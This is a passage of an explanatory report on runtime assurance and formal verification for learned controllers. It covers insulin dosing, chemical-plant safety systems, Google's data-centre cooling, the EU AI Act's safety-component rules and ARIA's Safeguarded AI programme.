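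Their proof had to refer to the user's true glucose level, which the software never has. They assumed that the sensor's errors stay within the manufacturer's stated bounds and that nobody has tampered with the sensor or pump hardware.

Exercise changes how the body responds to insulin, so a proof cannot assume that this response stays the same. GlucOS therefore compares the observed change in glucose with the change it calculated. If glucose is falling at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than expected, GlucOS stops the insulin. If this lasts more than two hours, it alerts the user and hands over dosing. This is runtime assurance for the model of the patient, and even a verified dosing network would need it.

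The closest example of a verified learned controller is for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. *Vancomycert* (2026) proves a property of a neural network's outputs that implies its doses will never raise the drug's concentration above the toxic level, however long treatment lasts.

A simplified model shows how a property of single doses can give a guarantee without a time limit. Suppose a drug spreads at once through a volume V of the body, and the body only removes it between doses. If the concentration is c and the limit is L, a dose D is safe when

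D ≤ V(L − c).

If the network always obeys this rule, no dose can raise the concentration above L, and the concentration only falls between doses. With V = 50 litres, L = 40 mg/L and c = 15 mg/L, the largest safe dose is 1,250 mg. But the proof depends on the estimate of V. If the patient's true volume is 35 litres, that dose raises the concentration to about 51 mg/L. A network that never gives the drug also obeys the rule, so the rule does not protect against an untreated infection.

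Insulin dosing is a harder case, because a dose acts long after delivery and meals and exercise disturb its effect. Daggitt's *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) combines a proof about a drug-dosing network with one about how the drug behaves in the body, using software that checks every step. More general proofs would need further mathematical tools, which Daggitt considers modest. Variation between patients is probably the greater obstacle. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight safety-focused learning methods on simulated diabetes patients unlike those in training, and adds a runtime shield that forecasts each patient's glucose. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) pair a learned insulin controller with a forecaster and a layer that estimates the forecast's uncertainty.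 Such statistical estimates may be wrong for a patient unlike those used to calibrate them.

### Where a proof could still sell

Instead of proving that a dosing network obeys the rule D ≤ V(L − c), a programmer can enforce the rule with one line of code that delivers the smaller of the network's dose and the limit. That line depends on the same V and the same measurement as the proof, and it still works after the company retrains the network. The proof adds only the knowledge that the limit will never change a dose.

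Proof may be more useful for showing that a network copies an accepted algorithm. At four bytes per parameter, an 11-kilobyte network has about 2,800 parameters, roughly a fifth as many as one ACAS Xu network, so current verifiers should be able to handle its size. A proven maximum difference in dose would apply even to rare errors, which an average from 15 people can't rule out. This maximum would be harder to prove than one for ACAS Xu, because the network copies an optimisation routine instead of a table. A manufacturer could use the proof to support a claim of equivalence, but would still have to supply the clinical data that the FDA requires.

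## Industrial plants: rules that keep AI outside the safety function

Unlike an insulin pump, which can safely stop for only a few hours, most chemical plants can stay shut down for as long as their engineers need. Process engineers have long built their safety systems around the option of shutting down. One control system runs the plant, and a second, independent system shuts it down if a measurement such as pressure or temperature passes a set limit. This resembles a Simplex architecture whose fallback is a shutdown, but the monitor is simpler because it doesn't predict where the plant is heading. Engineers choose the limit in advance so that a shutdown at that point still comes in time.

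An owner can therefore put a learned controller in the control system and leave the safety system unchanged. European law may give owners another reason to keep the learned controller out of the safety system.

### Separate control and safety systems

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety systems built from electronics and software, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries. Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, a post on an engineers' forum, explains that plants have control systems mainly for economic reasons. Even a control system with no safety role should be sufficiently independent of the protection system, and its failures shouldn't trigger that system more often than the designers allowed for.

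If a plant's control and safety systems read the same faulty thermometer, the plant can overheat without either reacting. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, lists such shared failures among the reasons to separate the two systems. It also notes that older safety systems typically had no connection to the control system, whereas integrated designs are increasingly common. These designs may keep separate processors for safety while sharing other equipment, so an owner who adds a neural network has to check that it can't interfere with the safety system through the shared equipment.

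IEC 61508 grades each safety function by its safety integrity level, or SIL. According to a guide by the equipment maker ABB, engineers express the target as a probability of failure on demand for functions that the plant needs no more than once a year, and as a rate of dangerous failures per hour for those it needs more often or all the time.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
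|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose a controller lets the pressure in a reactor rise dangerously once every ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 200, which is within SIL 2. The reactor then bursts about once in 2,000 years. This calculation depends on how often the controller fails but not on why, so a neural network that failed at the same rate could replace the controller without changing the result.

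IEC 61511 also limits the reliability that designers may claim for a conventional controller. Unless the control system itself meets the standard, they must assume that it fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. An ordinary controller with an excellent record therefore has little advantage over a learned one in the safety analysis.

The owner still has to justify the figure of ten years. If the neural network made a dangerous mistake every year, the reactor would burst about once in 200 years. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten years, the owner would need 30 years of operation without such a mistake. A learned controller could also trigger the safety system more often than its predecessor did, because optimisers often save money by running closer to the limits. Restricting the controller's commands is more practical than waiting 30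 years. Owners also have a commercial reason to restrict them, since every shutdown stops production.

### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google began using neural networks to recommend cooling settings for its data centres, and managers decided whether to follow each recommendation. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports energy savings of around 40% in the cooling systems. But the operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and in August 2018 Google announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several sites.

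*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled cooling in data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded actions in which it had low confidence, checked the rest against limits set by the operators, and chose those that would use the least energy. It sent them to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before carrying them out.

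If the AI broke a limit anyway, the system automatically began a gradual transition to a neutral state. Operators could take over at any time, which returned the site to its conventional control rules.

This is runtime assurance in most respects, with the old rules as the fallback controller. The five-minute cycle left ample time for checks, whereas a driverless car has only fractions of a second. Gamble and Gao don't explain how the local check worked. If it only compared each command with a fixed range, it could have accepted a series of individually reasonable commands that slowly overheated the servers. Continuous monitoring would then have had to catch the problem. They also don't report how often the system rejected a command or fell back on the old rules.

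Compared with performance before AI control, energy savings were 12% when autonomous control began and about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the growing amount of training data, although it's impossible to tell from their graph how much was due to other changes over the same months. They had confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in return for safety, and planned to widen the range later. But the difference between 40% and 30% doesn't measure how much those restrictions reduced the savings, because the two figures may not share a baseline.

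In January 2026, Data Centre Magazine (2026) described the system as deployed across Google's worldwide fleet, using reinforcement learning to adapt to changing conditions and workloads. The magazine reported a 40% cut in cooling energy. The same figure was given for the old recommendation system, so it may not be a new measurement of autonomous control.

Google's system shows that a company can operate a learned controller in an industrial facility without proving anything about its neural network. It is weaker evidence about chemical plants, because overheating a reactor can kill people, while overheating a data centre mainly threatens equipment and service. A chemical plant would need an independent shutdown system as well as checks like Google's.

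### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

Established functional safety standards contain little about AI, and some forbid it in safety functions. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed this in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report covers AI inside a safety function, AI tools for developing one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control.

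It proposes four levels of use. At Level A, the AI is part of the safety system. At Level B, engineers use the AI only to develop that system. At Level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At Level D, segregation and control of the AI's behaviour prevent any effect on the safety function.

The report also divides AI technology into classes. Engineers can develop Class I under existing standards, while Class II needs additional verification and testing methods. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III.

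At Level D, the class makes no difference. The owner applies the existing standards to the safety system, and the neural network may keep learning while it runs. At Level C, training must finish before the network is used, Class II requires extra work, and Class III has no accepted solution.

An independent shutdown system does not automatically put a learned controller at Level D. One example of Level C in TR 5469 is an AI technique that changes how often the plant needs its safety system. A neural network whose mistakes cause shutdowns fits that description. To reach Level D, the reactor's owner would probably also need conventional limits between the network and the valves, so that even its worst commands didn't add to the demands on the safety system.

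The report warns that simple output limits can restrict an AI controller so much that it behaves like the limiter, which leaves no reason to have the controller. For machines whose state changes gradually, the report instead recommends basing the limits on the states from which the machine can recover. A monitor may itself use AI, but designers then have to justify its independence from the controller.

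Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* describes the technical report of that name as guidance with no mandatory requirements. Nemko, a certification company, names ISO/IEC TS 22440 as the forthcoming successor. The successor will be a technical specification, which can contain requirements, so if it keeps Levels C and D, an owner's choice between them could carry more weight with assessors.

### "Safety component" in European law

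The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI, including risk management, data quality, technical documentation and human oversight. AI in an industrial plant can be high-risk in two main ways. It can be a safety component of a regulated product that an outside body must assess, such as a machine or pressure vessel, or a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure, such as electricity, gas or water supply. For infrastructure, the operator must also be an officially designated "critical entity", according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

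The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, clarifies that a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component without that purpose still qualifies as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property.

The amendment added Article 6(1a), which excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation and automation. It also added Article 6(1b), which overrides that exclusion for AI systems "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety".

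The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties and changed how they reach machinery:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in critical infrastructure and other listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, and equivalent rules for machinery (the latest date) |

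The trade association AREA (2026) still listed the January date for the Machinery Regulation in its July update. Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should therefore not need separate assessments for the AI and the machine. Pressure equipment remains under the AI Act's full regime, so a chemical plant could face both sets of rules.

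Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the change, arguing that AI increasingly performs safety-critical functions that mechanical guards or people once performed. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. Which view is right depends largely on how closely the Commission's new requirements follow the old ones.

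According to the European Parliament's summary, the Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is unclear whether this includes a neural network that stops learning before the machine goes on sale. The testing company Intertek (2025) thinks most machine-learning components count, because their behaviour evolved during training. On the more literal reading, a fixed network doesn't count, because its behaviour no longer evolves.

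Official guidance on AI safety functions is late. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that the Commission's drafting group had not fully approved the relevant text. A manufacturer can avoid this uncertainty by using a conventional safety function and using AI only for ordinary control.

### Whether a conventional safety system keeps the AI exempt

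The argument for exemption is strongest when the AI only optimises the plant and an independent system handles every danger it could create. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) supports this with the example of AI that makes a household gas burner more efficient. Although efficiency is not a safety function, the AI is a safety component if the product's design allows an AI failure to cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. This implies that a different design, such as one with an independent device that cuts off the gas in time, could keep the same AI out of the category. The Commission also lists system architecture and failure modes as key evidence.

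The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* does not classify AI that predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline as high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems remain independent. It also exempts AI that forecasts electricity demand to optimise a grid, because other systems handle the core safety functions.

The opposing reading starts from Article 6(1b), which contains no exception for AI behind a safety system. The draft guidelines define endangerment as an increase in hazard. In the reactor example, each dangerous mistake by the controller has a one in 200 chance of causing a burst, so a controller that makes one every year instead of every ten years makes a burst ten times as likely. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the controller's failure endangers people even though the shutdown system usually works.

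The pipeline and grid examples are also weak precedents for a learned controller, because those systems only predict. In its examples, the Commission treats AI that acts directly on equipment more strictly. AI that times a lift's doors and detects obstacles may be a safety component even if its stated purpose is efficiency. AI that assists with lane keeping may also be a safety component, although a human driver could often correct its mistakes. AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk too.

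The disagreement is about whether a regulator should judge the AI's failure with or without the safety system working. The amended Act does not settle this. The draft guidelines require more than a theoretical possibility of failure and require companies to consider danger "in the product context", which favours counting the safety system. But they give no probability below which the remaining danger no longer matters. They are also non-binding and predate the July amendment. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reported that a final version was due by the end of 2026.

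A learned controller behind a conventional safety system can therefore probably avoid the high-risk duties, but only if the owner has a failure analysis showing that the independent system covers every hazard the AI could cause, including new ones. A plant's existing shutdown system might handle excess pressure but not a robot arm that moves unexpectedly. The analysis should also show that the AI won't place more demands on the safety system than it was designed for, a condition process engineers already apply.

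AI in a machine is high-risk only if the machine also belongs to a category subject to outside assessment, and many machines don't. Under the draft guidelines, a manufacturer can't avoid this classification by choosing self-assessment where the law allows it.

Data-centre cooling is a relatively clear case. Under Article 6(1a), AI that only optimises cooling is not a safety component, and the override in Article 6(1b) mentions health and safety but not property. If a failure could only damage servers, the controller appears to be exempt. AI that controls the fire alarm in the same building is on the Commission's list of high-risk systems.

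### What this means for proofs

Neither part of the definition exempts AI that has been proved safe. An AI camera system that stops a robot when a person enters the robot's work area is a safety component, however strong the proof, because its purpose is safety. A proof might help the manufacturer pass the assessment, but it would not remove the need for one. The manufacturer can keep AI out of the safety function by using a conventional light curtain, which stops the robot whenever anything breaks a beam.

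A conventional limit on an ordinary plant controller's commands would support the claim that the controller can't endanger anyone. A proof that its neural network never issues a dangerous command could support the same claim, but less easily, as with insulin doses.

Proof is more useful where AI must perform the safety function because a conventional device would stop the machine too often. A light curtain can't tell a worker from a pallet, so a factory where robots and people share a floor may need cameras and a neural network. That network would need the strictest assessment, and its manufacturer might pay for better evidence, although networks that process camera images remain the hardest to verify.

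## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: a public programme to prove demand for verified controllers

Few companies have had a commercial reason to pay for a proof about a neural network. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, set out to give them that reason with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its first director, the software engineer David Dalrymple (known as davidad), wanted to show that AI could run important physical systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, and that organisations would choose to use it.

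### The proposed workflow

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argued that the usual ways of checking advanced AI can reveal a danger but can't rule one out. Evaluators put a fixed set of questions to a model, or skilled testers try to provoke it into unsafe behaviour. If they find nothing, a user may still find a prompt that they did not try. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every situation in which the system might start:

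for every C in I, P(unsafe behaviour, starting from C) ≤ p.

Here I is the set of plausible starting conditions, C is any one of them, and p is the largest risk people have agreed to accept.

The work begins with a world model, a mathematical description of whatever the AI will affect, such as a power grid and the demand on it. Experts write the model with help from AI, and people review every change. The experts also write a specification of what may and may not happen in the model. An AI then trains a controller and searches for a proof certificate, a record of the argument that the controller meets the specification. A proof checker simple enough for engineers to verify must confirm the certificate before anyone deploys the controller. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". It is unrelated to the method of the same name that reduces needless interventions.

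A proof can be checked without trusting the AI that wrote it, so even a very capable and unreliable AI could write the proofs. But the check doesn't show whether the world model is accurate or the specification is sensible, so people have to judge both.

One example in the thesis shows how difficult that can be. It allows at most a one in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Under this rule, a controller is not to blame for a power cut that a storm would have caused anyway. But a grid collapses if nobody balances it, so the rule would also excuse almost any harm the controller did. A grid operator would instead need to compare the AI with the control system it replaces.

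A certificate is often much easier to check than to find. One kind that Dalrymple lists, the supermartingale, extends the Lyapunov function to partly random systems. It gives each state x a nonnegative number V(x) that is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If V does not increase on average after one step from any state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from x is at most V(x).

For example, suppose a controller orders a drug for a hospital. Each day the stock rises by one box with probability 0.9 and falls by one box with probability 0.1, and the unsafe state is an empty shelf. If k is the number of boxes, V = (1/9)^k passes the check, because

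0.9 × (1/9)^(k+1) + 0.1 × (1/9)^(k−1) = (1/9)^k.

A hospital that starts with five boxes therefore has at most a 1 in 59,049 chance of ever running out, which meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. With four boxes the bound is 1 in 6,561, which is above that limit.

The check can also expose a hidden assumption. If the storeroom can hold only ten boxes, the stock can't rise when the room is full, so the average value of V increases from that state and the checker rejects the certificate. The rejection is correct because a limited store will eventually run out.

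### Three doubts

Dalrymple organised the programme around three objections that sceptics might raise. One is that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. ARIA would respond by building tools to let non-mathematicians, such as grid engineers, develop models and specifications of their own systems.

Sceptics might also say that training an AI to provably meet such a specification would not be economically competitive. ARIA planned to answer with a learned controller that had proven limits on its risk and outperformed controllers without such limits, at least in simulation. Finally, sceptics might say that the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. Dalrymple would answer with an organisation that kept a guaranteed system in everyday use.

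The objection about adoption matters most to a company that hopes to sell proofs, but ARIA's planned comparisons left out an important competitor that a manufacturer would also consider, an unproven network behind a monitor. ARIA intended to compare guaranteed AI with existing operations and with uncertified AI. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's call for an organisation to do the machine-learning work, gives loops of language-model agents as an example of uncertified AI. A verified controller could beat both baselines and still cost more than a monitored controller that performed equally well.

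Dalrymple's larger hope, beyond creating a market, was that a convincing demonstration would change perceptions of how long guaranteed AI systems would take to develop and how much value they would deliver. Using a simple game-theory model, he argued that the main developers of AI could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems, but only if the necessary research took less than 15 years and the restricted AI delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. A chart in the revised edition, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), puts the prevailing perception at about 30 years and 3%.

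### Regulated sectors as the first customers

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for application teams, sought customers in safety-critical fields where AI was still too unreliable to use at scale. An online shop has little reason to pay for a guarantee because it can tolerate an AI that is sometimes wrong, but a grid operator can't, and may use no learned controller at all. A guaranteed controller would then compete with the existing way of running the grid rather than with cheaper AI, and any improvement over current practice could help pay for the proof.

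ARIA wrote about trust and reliability rather than regulation itself, but many of the fields it listed are heavily regulated, including power grids, railway signals, medical devices and aircraft.

ARIA also required that scientists already understand the system, so that the difficulty lay in its many interacting parts. The problem had to come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to beyond current methods, and an existing method had to be available for comparison. Full deployment had to be worth billions of pounds. A power grid fits these conditions well because its physics is familiar and engineers can start with one street and work up to a country.

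Monitoring each controller separately may also not be enough on a grid. Suppose 100 homes share a transformer that can supply 500 kW, and each home has a car charger that draws 7 kW. If the learned controllers in all the homes start charging in response to the same fall in price, the chargers draw 700 kW in total, although each is drawing its normal amount. A fixed limit of 5 kW per charger would prevent the overload, but it would also slow charging on a night when only 40 cars were plugged in, which could safely draw 280 kW between them.

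A central monitor could adjust the limits if it could communicate quickly with every charger. Each charger could also measure the local voltage and cut back when it dropped, though it might do so needlessly. A proof that the controllers can never together overload the transformer would be valuable, but it would have to account for the behaviour of every other appliance in the 100 homes.

The weak point in ARIA's reasoning is the assumption that a controller needs a proof to be trusted. The FDA does not require a proof for insulin software, and chemical plants rely on independent shutdown systems instead. If a conventional safety system can make an unproven controller acceptable, customers in regulated sectors have the same reason as anyone else to buy the cheaper option. Regulation can also delay the sale of a verified controller, because the supplier must first persuade the regulator to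 accept an unfamiliar kind of evidence.

### What the application teams produced

ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for pilot projects lasting 12 to 15 months. Some teams would develop products, and others would represent customers. ARIA asked the developers for test problems of increasing difficulty, data or simulators, ways to measure performance, and a credible route to deployment. It expected the developers to write their models and specifications by hand, because the programme's own AI tools did not exist yet.

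Even a successful pilot would therefore show only that customers were interested, not that they would buy a verified controller. A second phase would test that more directly, with two to four teams sharing more than £8 million and delivering working products or trials by the end of 2027.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page features SAILS, a pilot team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its leaders, Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, run the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified what it considered the most promising uses for guaranteed AI. This is useful market research, and part of it addresses the doubt about specifications.

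In an interview with ARIA (2026) that June, HASH's leaders said it could take a while to discover that two people meant completely different things by "model" or "specification". They hoped to spend the next year moving from technical foundations to real applications, with companies in biopharma, chemicals, defence and food. This suggests the supply-chain work had attracted interest but had not yet produced a verified controller in daily use.

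Another project, SAGEflex, sought to coordinate many small devices on a power grid, such as electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many learned controllers train together. It ran from February 2025 to May 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*. Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex* attributes the method's lack of industrial adoption to its lack of safety guarantees. The team aimed to give grid operators the confidence to use it (University of Oxford, 2025). This supports ARIA's view of the market, but it is the researchers' account of what operators want, not an operator's commitment to buy.

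Thomas Morstyn, who leads SAGEflex, also co-wrote a paper on the same problem. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) trains a separate neural network for each device. Each network acts on local readings without communicating with the others. Training uses a model of the electrical network to account for the devices' combined effect. This could help with the shared transformer, but training controllers to respect a limit does not prove that they always will. It is unclear whether ARIA's funding paid for the work.

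### Runtime assurance inside the programme

Dalrymple treated runtime assurance as an option for his own programme as well as a rival to it. His thesis lists several ways to obtain a controller that can pass the checker. One is to use the verifier's counterexamples as extra training data. Another is to include the verifier in the deployed system, if it is fast enough to run during operation. His example is the Black-Box Simplex Architecture, which engineers can certify without proving anything about the network. The guaranteed product that ARIA hoped to demonstrate could therefore have been a form of Simplex.

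He also recommended adding a monitor to networks that engineers had proved safe in advance. The monitor would compare sensor readings with the assumptions behind the proof and warn when the real world no longer matched the model.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) developed these ideas into a general framework. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex. The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system by three components: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. It also ranks methods for each. Verifiers range from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing to Level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Strong guarantees begin at Level 8, where the verifier can calculate how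 much of the range of possibilities is left unchecked.

The guarantee applies to the AI together with the hardware and software around it. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly include verification during operation in their approach, as well as verification in advance. A learned driver behind a proven monitor could therefore qualify as guaranteed safe AI, even though the driver itself is not verified.

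They want a fallback as well, because the world model may be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

For a controller that acts once a second, with ε at one in a million, that is about 99.6% over an hour but only about 92% over a day. A better proof of the controller would not improve either figure. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system for signs that the model is inaccurate and disabling the AI if they appear. A moving car would still need a controller, so they call for a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. In their driverless-car example, the backup has a more limited specification and depends on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

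Their economic argument also applies to runtime assurance. They expect verification to become cheaper with use, because developers can reuse specifications and tools for each new AI system but must repeat thorough testing every time. A company that keeps the same proven monitor for each new network could save even more.

By April 2025, ARIA was asking in its machine-learning call for a "backup" policy that would take over when safety verification failed. Much like the fallback controller in a Simplex system, this policy would have stronger guarantees in a wider variety of situations but would perform less well. ARIA planned to award £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for this and related work on modelling, reasoning and verification.

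### The change of course

ARIA never made that award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the capabilities ARIA had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that the agency would probably have rejected all the applicants. When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection at once, and the chief executive agreed.

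In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase for physical applications. It allowed the existing pilots to finish and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, replaced him as director.

In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann confirmed that the £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, would go to tools instead. ARIA wants these tools to let large numbers of AI agents write models, software and proofs that people can still review. Ammann also made cybersecurity the first area of application.

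The main reason was the pace of AI progress. ARIA had expected to need specially trained models to make its mathematical tools useful, but *Safeguarded AI* (Vilkinsons, 2026) explains that the programme no longer regards this training as a prerequisite. ARIA had also thought that developers might not make the most dangerous models openly available, and had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy them. It concluded that events had disproved this assumption and that better protection against cyberattacks was more urgent.

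Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. This is a considerable retreat from Dalrymple's hope that commercial success would help bring about such an agreement.

ARIA cancelled the second phase, which could have tested demand, so Dalrymple's question about whether anyone would use guaranteed AI in physical systems remains open. ARIA did not give competition from runtime assurance as a reason for the cancellation. It also did not report that grid operators preferred monitors, that customers had refused to pay for proofs, or that verified controllers had performed badly. ARIA might have kept the phase if the pilots had found eager buyers, but nothing in its account shows this.

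Cybersecurity work will not settle whether there is demand for verified controllers. In 2024 ARIA excluded verified software from its applications call because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attack, even on a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

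A proof about a firewall also needs no model of the weather, the road or a patient's body. If ARIA's cybersecurity teams succeed, that will be good evidence that AI can help verify conventional software on a larger scale, but much weaker evidence that a grid operator would buy a verified neural network.

### Neural controllers in the 2026 thesis

Neural controllers are still within the programme's scope. Ammann writes that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She proposes training a neural certificate instead, for example a second network that acts as a Lyapunov function. AI would do the difficult search, and a small trusted program would check the result.

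Researchers have already done something similar for the small simulated drone in the network verification competition. A certificate for a national grid would have to cover a much larger system, and checking it could still take a lot of computation.

Ammann also describes automated systems with "a main controller, runtime monitor, and backup controller", the parts of a Simplex system, and wants certificates for their combined behaviour. Her description does not require a separate proof of the main controller, so a future customer could buy ARIA's kind of assurance and still use an unverified neural network as that controller.

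ARIA still funds some of the underlying mathematics. Its *Safeguarded AI* theory projects include Mirco Giacobbe's work on supermartingale certificates, Alessandro Abate's on certifying AI agents, and Stefano Gogioso's on calculations for neural network verification. These projects could make closed-loop proofs more practical, even if nobody builds a product with them during the programme.

There is little time left to build one. Ammann still lists power grids, medical devices, industrial plants and aircraft among the possible applications. In May 2026 ARIA had not yet allocated all its application funding, and she left open whether to hold another call in 2027. The programme ends in December 2027, so a team selected that year would have less than a year, compared with about 18 months under the original schedule.

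ARIA is currently inviting proposals for security-critical software components with machine-checked proofs, through its *Safeguarded AI* funding page. Selected teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will attack each system they verify. ARIA has not yet named the winners of its first cybersecurity call, which closed on 1 July 2026, and it does not appear to have announced a verified neural controller in operational use.

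## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Proofs are scarce among the monitors that companies already use, as well as among neural controllers.

| System | What is monitored | Proof of the monitor | What the fallback does | Evidence | On sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 ground collision system, the model for ASTM F3269 | Human pilot | None reported | Rolls level and pulls up | 1,670 test recoveries; 12 or 13 pilots saved | In military service |
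| Collins collision avoidance | Neural route planner | None reported | Supplies a conventional planner's route | Flight tests | No |
| ACAS Xu with part of its table | Neural networks | Proof of where the networks match the table | Looks up the table | Two aircraft at fixed speeds | No |
| Black-Box Simplex | Any controller | Theorem, if every check is sound | Follows the last approved plan | Simulations | No |
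| Waymo robotaxi | Learned driver | None reported; the checker uses AI | Undisclosed for rejected paths; waits for staff at some dark signals | 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers | Yes, as a ride service |
| Cruise robotaxi | Learned driver | None reported | Stopped or pulled over after a collision | Dragged a pedestrian in 2023 | Withdrawn |
| Nvidia software in the Mercedes CLA | Learned driver | None reported | Appears to substitute its own path | Company tests | Yes |
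| Approved insulin pumps | Conventional dosing software | Not required | Reduces or stops insulin | Clinical data | Yes |
| GlucOS insulin system | Neural dosing network | Partial | Limits doses or stops insulin | 21 virtual patients; one full user | No |
| Google data-centre cooling | Neural networks | None reported | Restores the old control rules | About 30% energy savings | In use at Google |
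| Chemical plant shutdown system | The whole plant | Graded for reliability | Shuts the plant down | Long industrial use | Yes |
| ARIA's pilot projects | Grid and supply-chain controllers | Proof was the aim | A backup policy was planned | Pilot studies | No |

No system on sale combines a learned controller with a monitor that has a published proof. Waymo and Nvidia come closest, but their evidence consists of tests, certificates and driving records. Runtime assurance is well ahead commercially, but often without the small proven core that Sha proposed.

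### Conditions that favour runtime assurance

The F-16 and the chemical plant are the strongest cases because each has a one-line specification. The F-16 must stay above the ground, and the plant must keep its pressure below a limit. The monitor can therefore check an exact condition, and engineers can prove the monitor correct against it.

Camera perception has no equivalent of a pressure limit. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which uses vision-based landing as its example, lists translating a system's safety rules into criteria for a neural network as a challenge in itself. Researchers have responded with monitors trained on data to flag unreliable inputs. These may catch unfamiliar images, but they are much harder to prove correct than a pressure limit.

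The monitor also needs reliable measurements. The F-16 has satellite positioning and a stored map, whereas Cruise's software had to estimate a pedestrian's position from a brief view of her leg. A conventional monitor can treat a neural network as a black box if it can check the network's output against another source of observations, which manufacturers that rely on cameras often lack.

The fallback must be able to reach a safe state in time and stay there, but systems differ in how long they can safely stay stopped. A chemical plant can remain shut down indefinitely, an insulin pump can stop for a few hours, and a robotaxi can wait as long as it doesn't block an ambulance, but an airliner on its final approach has to keep flying.

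Finally, interventions must be rare enough to preserve the benefit of the learned controller. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a monitor could guarantee safety by rejecting every input, which would make the network useless. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into monitors for simulated laboratory robots, and reports that these intervened at rates of 0.5% or less without reducing the robots' success. But the safety layer itself recorded most of the violations, and the researchers used an independent check only in one controlled pouring experiment.

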